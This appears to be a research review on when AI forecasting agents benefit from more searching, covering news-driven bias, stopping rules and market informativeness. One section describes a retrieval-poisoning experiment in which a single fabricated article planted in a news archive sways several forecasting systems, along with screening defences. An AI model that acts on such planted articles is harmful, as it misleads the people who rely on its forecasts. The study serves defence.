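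Heuer notes that more information sometimes does make judgments more accurate, and that contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence. He argues that two kinds of information matter most: the values of the few variables that drive the outcome, and evidence about which variables those are. Further detail on variables the analyst has already considered mostly adds confidence. On this view, an agent that has read one account of a committee's split vote would gain more from learning how often split votes lead to a change than from reading five more accounts of the vote.

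### Why news coverage favours yes

Double counting can push a forecast in either direction, but news tends to push it up, because journalists write about things that happen or might happen. They report rumours that a minister will resign, but usually not that the minister stayed in office another week. Forecasting questions also tend to be about events that people have already speculated about, so a search returns that speculation. Most of the pages an agent finds will mention reasons for yes, whether or not the event is going to happen.

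The missing articles are evidence for no, but a search can't return them. Suppose a forecaster checks several independent trade journals about the drug and multiplies the odds by four for each report it finds, but makes no adjustment for the journals that printed nothing:

| Journals checked | Average forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected score if updating correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
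| 0 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.168 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.173 | 0.103 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.203 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.242 | 0.057 |

Every report in this example is genuine and independent. The chance of approval is still 0.30, so the average forecast should stay there however many journals the forecaster checks. Instead it climbs with each search, and after four journals the forecaster does worse than if it had never searched. This happens because the forecaster ignores the journals that carried no report. If two of four journals carried reports, for example, it updates only on those two reports.

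### Two small models given the news

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured something similar in real forecasts on 500 resolved questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, 15% of which resolved yes. Their system followed the design that Halawi and colleagues used for GPT-4 and reported the median of five forecasts. It searched an archive of 17.4 million articles, and they dated each article by when a crawler saved it, not by the date printed on the page. They checked 10,000 retrieved articles and found none from after the forecast date, so leakage is unlikely to have affected the results.

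News worsened the forecasts of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3, which have 7 billion and 8 billion weights. Qwen's Brier score went from 0.159 to 0.250, no better than answering 0.5 every time, and Hermes's went from 0.192 to 0.226. The market price scored 0.074.

The news articles slightly improved the models' discrimination, measured as the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. This chance rose from 0.71 to 0.72 for Qwen and from 0.72 to 0.75 for Hermes. The articles did harm by shifting the overall level of the forecasts. Qwen's average forecast rose from 0.33 to 0.49, further above the correct average of 0.15.

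A Brier score equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, so the size of this effect can be calculated. Qwen's average error was 0.18 without news and 0.34 with it, and the squares of these are 0.032 and 0.116. The difference of 0.083 accounts for nearly all of the 0.091 by which its score got worse. By the same calculation, the change in average error accounts for all of Hermes's loss.

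Qwen's average forecast was 0.20 on questions where it kept no articles and 0.46 where it kept three to five. Some of that gap may be justified, since events that get more coverage may be more likely to happen. A control suggests that adding articles can also raise forecasts by itself. When Lu and Zhang added five invented articles that gave equal weight to both sides, the average forecast should not have changed, but it rose by 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the system, and the Brier scores got worse.

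One reason may be that models favor outcomes mentioned in the news they retrieve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter forecaster on questions that required it to name an outcome. It was right 86–94% of the time when the retrieved news mentioned the correct answer and 26–33% when it didn't. Part of that difference must come from the first group of questions being easier, but a habit of picking outcomes mentioned in the news would also explain it. On a yes-or-no question, the news usually mentions the event itself, so the same habit would push the model towards "yes".

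Lu and Zhang measured several remedies. These are Qwen's Brier scores:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| News, no remedy | 0.250 |
| News from the 2,000 most common publishers only | 0.248 |
| One forecast per article and one without any, then the median | 0.222 |
| Prompt that stresses base rates, with fewer and more relevant articles | 0.184 |
| No news | 0.159 |
| Always answering 0.15 | 0.127 |

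Restricting the publishers made almost no difference, which suggests that disreputable sources were not the main problem. Making one forecast per article stops the model from counting articles that say the same thing as separate evidence. In the drug example, five copies of one report would give a median of 0.63, which is correct. But a median is no better than an average of separate runs at combining independent reports. The prompt about base rates helped most. It told the model that most questions of this kind resolve no and that coverage of a possibility isn't evidence that it will happen. It was introduced together with stricter article selection, so either change could have produced the gain. The model still did better with no news than with any of these remedies. A forecaster who knew roughly how rarely questions on these sites resolve yes would have beaten every version of the system,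 even without knowing in advance that exactly 15% of these questions would.

These results may not hold for much stronger models, since news improved GPT-4's score in a system of the same design. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on 60 scenarios and their inversions and found that 14 overestimated the chance of good outcomes, while Anthropic's two frontier models underestimated it. Post-training reduced optimism in the Qwen models but increased it in the Llama models, from which Hermes-3 derives. Optimism is not the same as a bias towards yes, but these findings show that a bias in one model family may be absent or reversed in another.

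### Misreading genuine articles

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested stronger models, GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked each model 150 prediction-market questions from the first seven months of 2025, with and without up to ten news snippets from before the question opened. The table averages the share of correct answers across the four models:

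| Subject | Without news | With news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

Accuracy across all six subjects fell only slightly, from 64% to 62%. Each subject had only 25 questions, so the fall in entertainment amounts to three or four questions per model, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

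The published Brier scores are less reliable than the accuracy figures. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but got a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its answers, each correct answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the worst possible average was 0.34. The model probably stated its confidence in "no" on some questions, and the scoring treated that number as the probability of "yes".

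In some transcripts, news led a model from a right answer to a wrong one. One question asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13. Without news, the model gave this a probability of 0.34, reasoning that the index was near a level it had struggled to pass. With news, it read about record highs and analysts' higher targets and raised its forecast to 0.54. The index did not finish above 6,050. Karkar and Chopra call this kind of error recency bias.

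Another question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. The model first said no with 0.85 confidence, because such policies take time to take effect. After reading headlines that called a rise likely, it switched to yes with 0.65 confidence, and it was wrong. Headlines like these often appear when no rise follows, so they should have moved the forecast only a little. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found a related weakness in controlled tests, where language models' confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable the evidence was. The model overreacted in both the index and tariff cases, which violates the theorem's assumption that the forecaster updates by Bayes' rule.

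The third error, which Karkar and Chopra call definition drift, came from articles about the wrong subject. A question asked whether MATS applications would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic programme that had opened its applications in March before, and it correctly answered yes. The search returned pages about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed its answer to no. More searches with the same words would have returned more pages about the trucking show. Checking that each page concerned the subject of the question might have prevented the error, but the experiment did not test that or any other remedy.

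Karkar and Chopra picked these examples to illustrate the errors and do not report how often each occurred.

### False articles and wide searches

Searching more also makes an agent more likely to come across false web pages. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, placed a single false article in an archive of real news and recorded how often different forecasting systems found it. On the same 60 questions about share prices, a system that ran one retrieval found it 17% of the time. Re-creations of two leading systems, one of which Alur and colleagues built, found it 88% and 90% of the time. Both run 8 to 10 agents that can each search up to six times. If every search had an independent 17% chance of finding the article, 13 searches would be enough to reach 90%.

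Wide searches also find genuine articles more often, so the extra exposure to false ones is harmful only if the forecaster gives them too much weight. All five models the researchers tested did this. When a false article contradicted their forecast, they usually switched to the article's side. Genuine articles that contradicted the forecast changed it about a third as often.

The large systems diluted the false article with other reading and averaged several agents' forecasts, so each exposure had less effect. This roughly offset their higher exposure on questions about share prices, but not on questions about politics. When the false article contradicted their original forecast, the large systems changed sides 63% and 74% of the time, compared with 31% for the system with one retrieval. Measuring accuracy might not reveal the problem, because a false article sometimes points to the outcome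 that happens anyway.

As with copied reports, the theorem fails here because the forecaster's probabilities are wrong. It assigns too low a probability to a report like this appearing when it is false. This error is difficult to correct because models can't check events that happened after their training. When four models were shown one article at a time and asked whether it was false, they flagged 98% of the false articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. A forecaster that dropped every article it suspected would lose nearly half of its real news. The models did much better when comparing articles. When told that exactly one of five was false, they identified it 94% of the time, but in practice a forecaster doesn't know whether any of its articles is false.

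Zhang and Stadie also measured a combined defence, in which a model screens out suspicious articles and separate runs forecast from different parts of the archive. It reduced the influence of small numbers of false articles. On questions with no false articles, it discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of the decisions. It also used 48 model calls, compared with one for a simple forecaster. Splitting the archive requires control of the search index, which an agent searching the open web doesn't have.

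## Agents that decide whether to keep researching

Further research improves some forecasts and worsens others, so an agent should ideally decide how much to do on each question. At each step, it can search again, think more about what it has found, adopt a market price or a historical base rate, or answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn to make this choice instead of following the same rule on every question, such as always searching.

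Most agents let the language model decide when to stop researching, within a fixed limit. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) examines how well this works for Search-R1, a search agent, on 200 questions with known answers. Search-R1 made 2.6 searches per question and got 46.5% of the answers right. It could already have answered correctly before 27% of its searches. On ten questions, it would have been right if it had stopped earlier, but it kept searching and gave a wrong answer.

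A fixed number of searches did about as well. Accuracy was 18.5% with no searches, 34.0% with one, 43.0% with two, 46.0% with three and 47.0% with four. Picking the best stopping point for each question would have raised accuracy to 51.5%, but that requires already knowing the answers. Some of the ten early answers may also have been lucky guesses.

### Training an agent on outcomes

*Do Your Own Research* describes an attempt to teach a model when to search by rewarding accurate forecasts. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The agent had up to ten turns and three web searches per question, and could also read pages and fetch financial data. Filters removed anything published after the forecast date, and the agent could not see the market price. The reward was one minus the Brier score, with no penalty for searching. The reward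 for failing to answer was 0.55, less than the 0.75 that a forecast of 0.5 always receives.

The researchers then tested the trained model, the untrained version and four frontier models on 265 later questions, all with the same tools. Training cut search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. (The untrained model's average is above the limit of three, so the count evidently includes attempts that the system refused.) Calibration error fell by 31%, from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions that the model answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%. These are the Brier scores, with 0.25 for any question left unanswered:

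| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 questions priced between 0.30 and 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Trained Qwen model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |

Neither the researchers' trained model nor Claude did better than always answering 0.5, and both did worse than that on the less settled questions. The researchers emphasize that their model finished ahead of every frontier model at about 5% of Claude's cost, but the 0.002 gap between it and Claude is far too small to rank the two. The tools may partly explain the poor results. In the one published transcript of a Claude run, two of its three searches returned nothing and a filter blocked the page it tried to read.

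When the models were given the market price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the price's own score. Hiding the price worsened the frontier models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 and the Qwen model's by about 0.04, with or without training. Each of these losses is several times larger than any gain the researchers measured from training. If an agent is allowed to look up the price, it should therefore do that before any research.

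The trained model searched less and forecast better, but this doesn't show that searching less caused the improvement. Training also changed how the model used evidence and stated probabilities. In a variant with search switched off, training still cut calibration error from 0.170 to 0.103, a larger proportional fall than in the main experiment. The reward also created an incentive to search less that was unrelated to accuracy, because each failed search used up one of the model's ten turns, and running out of turns without answering earned the lowest fixed reward. The researchers did not isolate the effect of searching, which would have required varying the trained model's search limit while holding everything else fixed.

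One of the trained model's runs shows how hard it is to know when to stop. The question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026, and the forecast date was June 11. The model started with a probability of 0.15, found mostly old material about Trump's first term, and gradually lowered its forecast to 0.08. Its third and last search returned an April article about current negotiations, and it raised its forecast to 0.75. It then read that the two sides were talking through mediators and submitted 0.20. The question resolved no. The market price was 0.11, which the model could have looked up in this version of the test but never did.

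If a forecast of 0.08 is well calibrated, later forecasts should average 0.08, so the forecast should reach 0.75 at most about one time in nine. The jump suggests that 0.08 was overconfident. The model had found nothing recent and had treated that as evidence against a meeting. If it had stopped when its forecast looked settled, it would have scored better, but only by luck, because it would have missed the most important article.

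### Choosing between research and a base rate

An agent can also choose among methods. In *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, Wang (2026) built ReliabilityRoute, which picks one of four methods for each ForecastBench question. The simplest is a historical analogue. To forecast whether an economic series will rise over the next 30 days, it counts how often the series rose over past 30-day periods, then adjusts the result slightly. The other three are a search procedure, a method that links pieces of evidence in a graph, and an imitation of Alur and colleagues' multi-agent system.

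The search procedure reads evidence stored with the benchmark, not the live web, and combines it with a fixed formula. The imitation of the multi-agent system is also a fixed program. The experiment therefore tests whether simple features of a question can predict which of several formulas will do best, and can't show when a language model should search the web.

ReliabilityRoute uses features such as whether a series has enough history, how far the market price is from 0.5, and how much the evidence conflicts. It compares each feature with a threshold. Wang tested it on 16 question sets from March to December 2025 and refitted the thresholds before each set, using only questions that had already resolved. These are the mean Brier scores:

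| Method | Mean Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| ReliabilityRoute, refitted before each set | 0.1839 |
| Always the historical analogue | 0.1841 |
| Always the search procedure | 0.1848 |
| ReliabilityRoute, thresholds fixed in 2024 | 0.1867 |
| Whichever method did best on each data source in 2024 | 0.1940 |
| Always the imitation multi-agent system | 0.2054 |

The refitted system beat the historical analogue by 0.0002, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. It had mostly learned to copy the analogue. On the set from October 26, 2025, it chose the analogue for 1,004 of 1,077 forecasts and never chose search. Picking the method that did best on each data source in 2024 did worse than using the analogue throughout, probably because some of those methods had done best by chance.

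On the October set, ReliabilityRoute with its fixed thresholds scored 0.1846, while a perfect router that picked the best method for every question scored 0.1196. Wang suggests that choosing a method for each question could matter a great deal, but notes that the perfect router uses the outcomes and so shows only an upper limit on performance.

Other routers probably can't close much of the gap to the perfect router, because it chooses between forecasts using the outcome. Suppose an event is a coin flip, and one method gives it a probability of 0.4 and another 0.6. A router with access to the outcome always picks the closer forecast and gets a Brier score of 0.16, but without that access the best possible expected score is 0.25. This kind of hindsight would also explain why the perfect router's calibration error, 0.237, was more than three times that of ReliabilityRoute.

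### Buying forecasts from a budget

*Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) tests whether agents can weigh the price of information against its benefit. In each of 1,251 cases, the agent decides how much electricity or cycle-hire capacity to provide on a future day. Unused capacity and unmet demand both add to its loss. The agent can use simple historical methods for free or buy forecasts from three specialised time-series models. It has 113,726 credits and 12 tool calls per case, and can check a forecast's price before buying it. The final score weights this loss and the share of the budget spent equally, and lower is better.

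| Policy | Decision loss | Credits spent | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best choice in hindsight | 0.290 | 1,053 | 0.239 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.304 | 2,802 | 0.396 |
| Free hour-of-day average | 0.317 | 0 | 0.515 |
| Always buy from the smallest model | 0.309 | 39,100 | 0.601 |
| Always buy from Chronos-2 | 0.305 | 108,783 | 0.865 |

GPT-6 Astra spent about 2.5% of its budget and made decisions as good as those based on buying a Chronos-2 forecast every time. It bought only cheap next-day forecasts and otherwise used free methods. On the combined score, it closed 43% of the gap between the best free method and the best choice in hindsight, though no agent could close the whole gap without hindsight.

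Nagashima tested eight configurations of smaller local models with and without access to the paid forecasts. Access did not significantly help any of them, and it made two much worse. In one case, for example, Gemma 4 12B spent 91% of its budget on forecasts that ended before the day in question, then submitted a plan from a free method. Another model used up its 12 tool calls in 1,245 of the 1,251 cases, usually without submitting a valid plan. An agent that uses its tools badly can lose more from the extra options than it gains from the information.

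Astra spent far less when its instructions told it to count the cost. On 16 cases, Nagashima told it to minimise either the decision loss alone or the combined score, which also includes cost. With the combined score, its spending fell by 98.5% and its decision loss rose by 1.6%. An agent that searches too much may be following instructions that never mention cost. The test was small, and its credits left out the cost of running the language model.

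### Choosing how hard to think

People who use a reasoning model usually have to set its effort level before they know whether a question is hard. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* compares reasoning effort to a credence good, economists' term for a service like car repair, where the buyer can't tell even afterwards how much of the work was necessary. Similarly, a user who gets a correct answer at high effort can't tell whether low effort would have been enough.

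The researchers ran eight models at several effort levels on mathematics problems, science questions, command-line tasks and software repairs. None of the tasks involved forecasting. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Models usually solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest tested level solved five tasks that it had failed at the second-highest level, and failed eight that it had solved there. Such losses are weak evidence of harm because each model attempted each of these tasks only once per level. In a separate set of coding tasks with four attempts per level, the reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

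The researchers then let each model choose its own effort level after reading the task. This had no consistent advantage over assigning levels at random. It worked much better to start at the lowest level, check the answer, and retry at the highest level only if the answer was wrong. This policy solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, for every model and benchmark. Across models, the median saving was 25% on the mathematics problems and 42% on the science questions.

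Part of the gain came from having a second attempt. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 77% when it started at low effort and retried at high effort, at $3.80 per task. With two attempts at high effort it solved 80%, at $6.04, so starting low mainly saves money.

A forecaster can't use this policy directly, because nobody can check a forecast until the event resolves. The forecaster can check parts of its work, such as the arithmetic in a share-price estimate or its reading of the resolution rule. A retry also takes time. When the researchers valued the user's waiting time at the average US wage, waiting made up at least 58% of the total cost on most of the multi-step tasks.

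### What the stopping rules ask an agent to know

None of these policies calculates the value of the next step as the theory recommends. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) gives the one-step rule for an agent that pays for tool calls, which is that the agent should make another call if the expected gain per unit of cost is at least the price it places on a unit of cost.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives the full solution, which works backwards from the last permitted step and so counts the value of being able to continue afterwards. The rules differ in how much they ask the agent to know:

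| Rule | Continue if | The agent must estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-step rule | The next step is worth its cost | How likely each finding is, and what it would change |
| Full solution | Some sequence of steps is worth its cost | The same for every later step |
| Wald's test | The odds are still between two bounds | How much more likely each finding is if the event will happen |
| Weitzman's rule | An unopened source could still beat the best result so far by enough | The range of results from each source |
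| Perfect-information limit | Knowing the answer would be worth more than the next step costs | Only its current probability and the payoffs |

The perfect-information limit, which *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also states, is the easiest to apply, but an overconfident agent will stop too early under it. With a forecast of 0.08, the agent in the Iran example would have calculated that further research could improve its expected Brier score by at most 0.074.

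Weitzman's rule is hard to apply to forecasting because it requires a way to score each answer as it arrives. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies the rule to repeated runs of one model, stopping when the best answer so far scores above a threshold. A forecaster can't tell which of its runs is best, so it has to average them.

### Estimating the gain from a search

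An agent needs a reliable estimate of its own accuracy to use most of these rules. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studied factual questions that a model could answer immediately or after one search. Searching reduces the reward by a fixed proportion. If that reduction is 5% and the model has a 60% chance of being right without searching, a search is worthwhile only if it would raise that chance above about 63%.

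The models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated at first, with an error of 0.618. Correcting it with data from earlier questions cut the error to 0.029. Models made better choices when they received the corrected estimates, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not produce the same improvement. However, the method assumes that the chance of being right after a search is the same for every question.

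*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) shows why that assumption matters. The researchers saved an agent's state partway through a question and ran it repeatedly from that point, sometimes making it answer and sometimes letting it search first. This directly measures the effect of searching, unlike a count of searches. On 1,632 questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia, searching raised the chance of a correct answer by 5.7 percentage points on average. The gain varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points.

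None of the prediction methods tested explained even 2% of this variation, and training on up to 1,100 questions barely helped. The methods did learn to predict how likely the agent was to be right overall. An agent can therefore predict that it will probably be wrong without being able to predict whether a search would help. Similarly, a forecast of 0.50 may mean either that the agent has not searched or that there is nothing to find.

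Ning and colleagues also tested a practical signal for when to search. The agent answered twice without searching, then searched only if the two answers disagreed. This saved 3,451 tokens per question compared with always searching, but the two trial answers used 2,210 of those tokens, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. At their main assumed price for tokens, the agent would have done better to search every time.

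Estimating the value of information is hard in forecasting as well as on factual questions. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to name the event that would most change the forecast on each of 293 Polymarket questions. For a question about a US recession, for example, a model might ask whether investment in AI data centres will fall within six months. The researchers then measured how far the market price moved around the time the answer became known. Even the best models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. The measure may understate their skill, because traders often anticipate news and move the price before it arrives.

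Where an agent searches also affects what it learns. Tao and colleagues found that switching between search services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models they tested. The services returned largely different pages for the same queries, so an agent that has stopped finding anything new on one service may still learn something from another. A rule that ignores which service the agent uses would miss this. Tao and colleagues' agents did about as well with short notes from earlier searches as when rereading everything, and used half as many input tokens. Because notes reduce the tokens needed for each further search, another search can be worthwhile even if its expected gain is smaller.

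### Acting on the estimate

An agent may keep searching even when it correctly judges its search results useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes failed and returned irrelevant paragraphs. When the researchers asked about individual results from a failed tool, the agents called them useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them without prompting. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

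Instructions helped only a little. When the prompt stated the step limit, three small models waited until the last step to answer, and doubling the limit roughly doubled their tool calls without improving their success when a source had failed. Telling the models to stop after five useless results worked partly for some and not at all for others. A rule in the surrounding software fixed the problem reliably. After five useless results, it allowed the models only to answer, and every model then did better when its source had failed.

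A forecasting agent could use the same rule, but it would also have to work out whether the tool had failed or there was nothing to find, since only the second should change its forecast.

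## What research earns in real markets

Economists measure price informativeness by how well today's share prices predict companies' later earnings, because nobody can observe what prices would be if traders had found all the information worth finding. If traders do useful research, the firms they value most highly should go on to earn more than other firms.

### How well share prices predict earnings

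Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have financial markets become more informative?*, studied non-financial firms in the S&P 500 index from 1960 to 2014. For each year, they compared firms using the equation

later earnings / assets now = a + b × log(market value / assets now) + c × (earnings now / assets now) + industry effect

Current earnings and industry appear in the equation because anyone can look them up, so the market deserves no credit for them. Informativeness is b multiplied by the standard deviation of the logarithm across firms. It measures how much more a firm later earns if its valuation is one standard deviation higher than that of an otherwise similar firm. These are the averages in cents per dollar of current assets:

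| Earnings predicted | 1960s | 1980s | 2000s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year ahead | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Three years ahead | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Five years ahead | 4.1 | 6.0 | 6.3 |

In the trend that Bai and colleagues fitted, informativeness rose between 1960 and 2010 by about 60% at the three-year horizon and about 80% at the five-year horizon. Most of the increase came before 1990, so cheap online information can't explain most of it.

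The result depends on the sample and the measure. With net income in place of earnings before interest and tax, the increases shrink to 25% and 50% and are no longer statistically significant. Outside the S&P 500, informativeness seems to have fallen, probably because many young, hard-to-value firms went public. In a first version of the paper from 2013, which used both stock and bond prices, Bai and colleagues reported no improvement since 1960.

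Greater disclosure by firms could also make prices predict earnings better, even if investors did no extra research. Bai and colleagues argue that investors' research did contribute, partly because price informativeness rose more among firms with high institutional ownership. They acknowledge that none of their tests is perfect.

Farboodi, Matray and Veldkamp (2018), in *Where Has All the Big Data Gone?*, attributed most of the rise to S&P 500 firms getting larger. In a later version covering 1962 to 2016, Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022), in *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, tried to separate what investors know from other influences on prices. For example, the price of a fast-growing firm reacts more strongly to the same earnings news, which raises measured informativeness even if investors know no more. After removing the effects of growth and volatility, they were left with a measure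 of data, defined as

data = 1 − (variance of a firm's earnings surprise given what the average investor knows / its variance before investors learn anything)

The measure excludes market-wide movements. It is 0 if investors know nothing specific about the firm and 1 if they know everything. The estimates below are for the 500 largest firms and for smaller ones. High-growth firms are those with a high market value relative to the book value of their assets.

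| Firms | 1960s | 1980s | 2000s | 2010s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, high growth | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Large, low growth | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Small, high growth | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Small, low growth | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Farboodi and colleagues conclude that investors learned much more about large high-growth firms and little more about the rest. The direction of this finding is more believable than the exact figures. The components they publish for large high-growth firms in the 2000s imply a value above 2, which is impossible in their model, so they capped the estimate at 0.95. Estimates for the other groups also vary erratically from decade to decade.

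One explanation is that the value of information depends on how much an investor can trade on it, so research on the largest firms became more valuable as they grew. For the same reason, information is worth less on thinly traded prediction markets.

### What the research costs and who pays for it

Bai and colleagues use figures from the economist Kenneth French's 2008 study of the cost of active investing to calculate that spending on price discovery has grown from 0.3% to 1% of GDP since 1980. Spending rose even though information became much cheaper over the same period.

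Grossman and Stiglitz's model can produce both trends. In the numerical case given earlier, total spending per trader is the cost of research multiplied by the share of traders who do it. This spending is zero when research costs $350, about $20 at $200, $14.50 at $50 and $5 at $5. As research gets cheaper, total spending first rises and then falls, while prices become more informative throughout. Large firms since 1980 fit the first stage, but this only weakly supports the model, because falling spending would have fitted it too.

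A shortfall in the average active fund doesn't show that research is wasted. Suppose the whole market returns 7%. Index investors, who hold every share in proportion to its value, earn 7%, so everyone else combined must also earn 7% before costs. Suppose also that half of the remaining money belongs to researchers, who spend 1% of their assets a year, and half to people who trade for other reasons. In Grossman and Stiglitz's equilibrium, researchers must earn 8% before costs to do as well as index investors, which leaves 6% for the other traders. The average active investor earns 6.5% after research costs, half a point less than an index investor, even though the research pays for itself exactly. The better test is whether investors who do research beat those who don't by at least its cost.

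*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites Sheng and colleagues (2026), who found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher than funds that didn't. If AI caused the difference, its users were earning more than the equilibrium return, as we would expect of the first users of a cheaper method. But funds with better analysts may have adopted AI sooner, which could also explain the difference.

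These figures describe the average result of a great deal of research, so an agent can't use them to decide whether to run its next search. According to Farboodi and colleagues, investors' information removed only about 17% of the uncertainty about small low-growth firms in the 2010s. If investors stopped where further research would have cost more than it earned, the remaining 83% reflects information that was too expensive to find or too small to trade on. An agent would then gain by researching these firms only if its costs were lower than other investors' or if it needed the forecast for something other than trading.

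### When cheap information displaces better information

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, cheaper research always makes prices more informative. *Data abundance and asset price informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2018) shows that this can fail when rough information arrives before precise information. In its model, a quick first signal is either correct or pure noise, and finding out which takes more work and time.

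Suppose a prediction-market contract starts at 50 cents, and a quick scan of the news gives a yes-or-no answer. With probability θ the scan finds the truth, and otherwise its answer is a coin flip. With θ = 0.8, the scan is right 90% of the time. A careful analyst can later find out whether the scan found the truth or its answer was a coin flip.

If nobody has traded on the scan, the price is still 50 cents when the analyst finishes. The analyst earns 50 cents per contract when the scan was genuine and nothing when it was noise, an average of 40 cents. If traders have already acted on a scan that said yes, the price is 90 cents. The analyst then buys and earns 10 cents if the scan was genuine, or sells and earns 40 cents if it was noise, an average of 16 cents. These are the analyst's average earnings per contract for three values of θ:

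| θ | Price ignores the scan | Price reflects the scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 15 cents | 21 cents |
| 0.5 | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| 0.8 | 40 cents | 16 cents |

Careful work is more profitable when the scan is unreliable, because the analyst can correct other traders' mistakes. If the scan is reliable, the price already contains most of what the analyst will find, so the work is less profitable.

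Suppose the careful work costs 20 cents per contract and θ is 0.8. Without the scan, the analyst does the work, and the final price has an expected Brier score of 0.05. Once the scan is cheap, the analyst stops doing it, the price stays at 0.90 or 0.10, and its expected score is 0.09. The cheap scan makes the price more accurate in the short run, when it would otherwise have been 0.50, but less accurate in the long run.

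In the full model, the fees for both kinds of information adjust to demand, and cheap information displaces careful work once its reliability passes a threshold below one half. Dugast and Foucault note that their result is consistent with the apparent decline in price informativeness outside the S&P 500. It also agrees with Brian Weller's finding that prices contain less information about future earnings where algorithmic traders are more active. Neither finding directly tests the model, since other differences between firms could explain both.

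Cheap AI research would have this effect only under four conditions. Its results must affect the price before those of slower work do. They must also be reliable enough. On an evenly balanced question, θ = 0.5 means being right 75% of the time. Careful work must stay expensive as well. If AI also cut the analyst's cost from 20 cents to 10, careful work would become profitable again and the long-run price would recover. Finally, the people who do careful research must depend on trading profits. A distributor deciding whether to stock a drug, for example, would still pay to check a doubtful report.

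A later paper by the same two economists, *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (2024), reaches a more favourable conclusion. In its model, investors search through data for the best predictor of an asset's value. More data can lead them to search less intensively, but prices always become more informative, which can lower asset managers' average performance. *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology* examines whether traders with better technology would study other traders' orders instead of the assets themselves, and concludes that in the long run they continue to do both.

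These theories imply different things about prices after a cheap research tool appears. Dugast and Foucault suggest testing theirs with sudden changes in the cost of raw data, such as the one caused by the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2009 requirement that firms file accounts in a machine-readable format. The release of a cheap research model could also provide a test if the model could research some firms much better than others. The hedge fund result can't show which theory is right, because adopters can earn more whether prices become more or less informative.

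### Accuracy and bias on prediction markets

Prediction markets allow a more direct test, because each question eventually resolves. Asterisk (2026) published an analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket by the head of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. The analysis began with about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to March 2026 and narrowed them to 6,797 on subjects that might be useful to people other than bettors.

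Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading had more accurate prices. Among shorter markets, measured 30 days and 7 days before they settled, trading volume had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy. This may be because entertaining subjects attract a lot of money from people who know little, or because a few people account for most of the trading on some markets. An agent therefore can't assume that a busy market's price is hard to beat, at least on short questions.

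Market accuracy improved until early 2025 and has not improved since, although AI forecasters got much better over that time. This doesn't show that AI research had no effect on prices, because the mix of questions changed and the median useful market attracted less trading.

Prices in thinly traded markets can be far off. In late 2021, a contract on whether Germany would record more than 35,000 Covid cases in a week traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved yes. But one case like this is weak evidence of bias, since events with a 3% chance sometimes happen.

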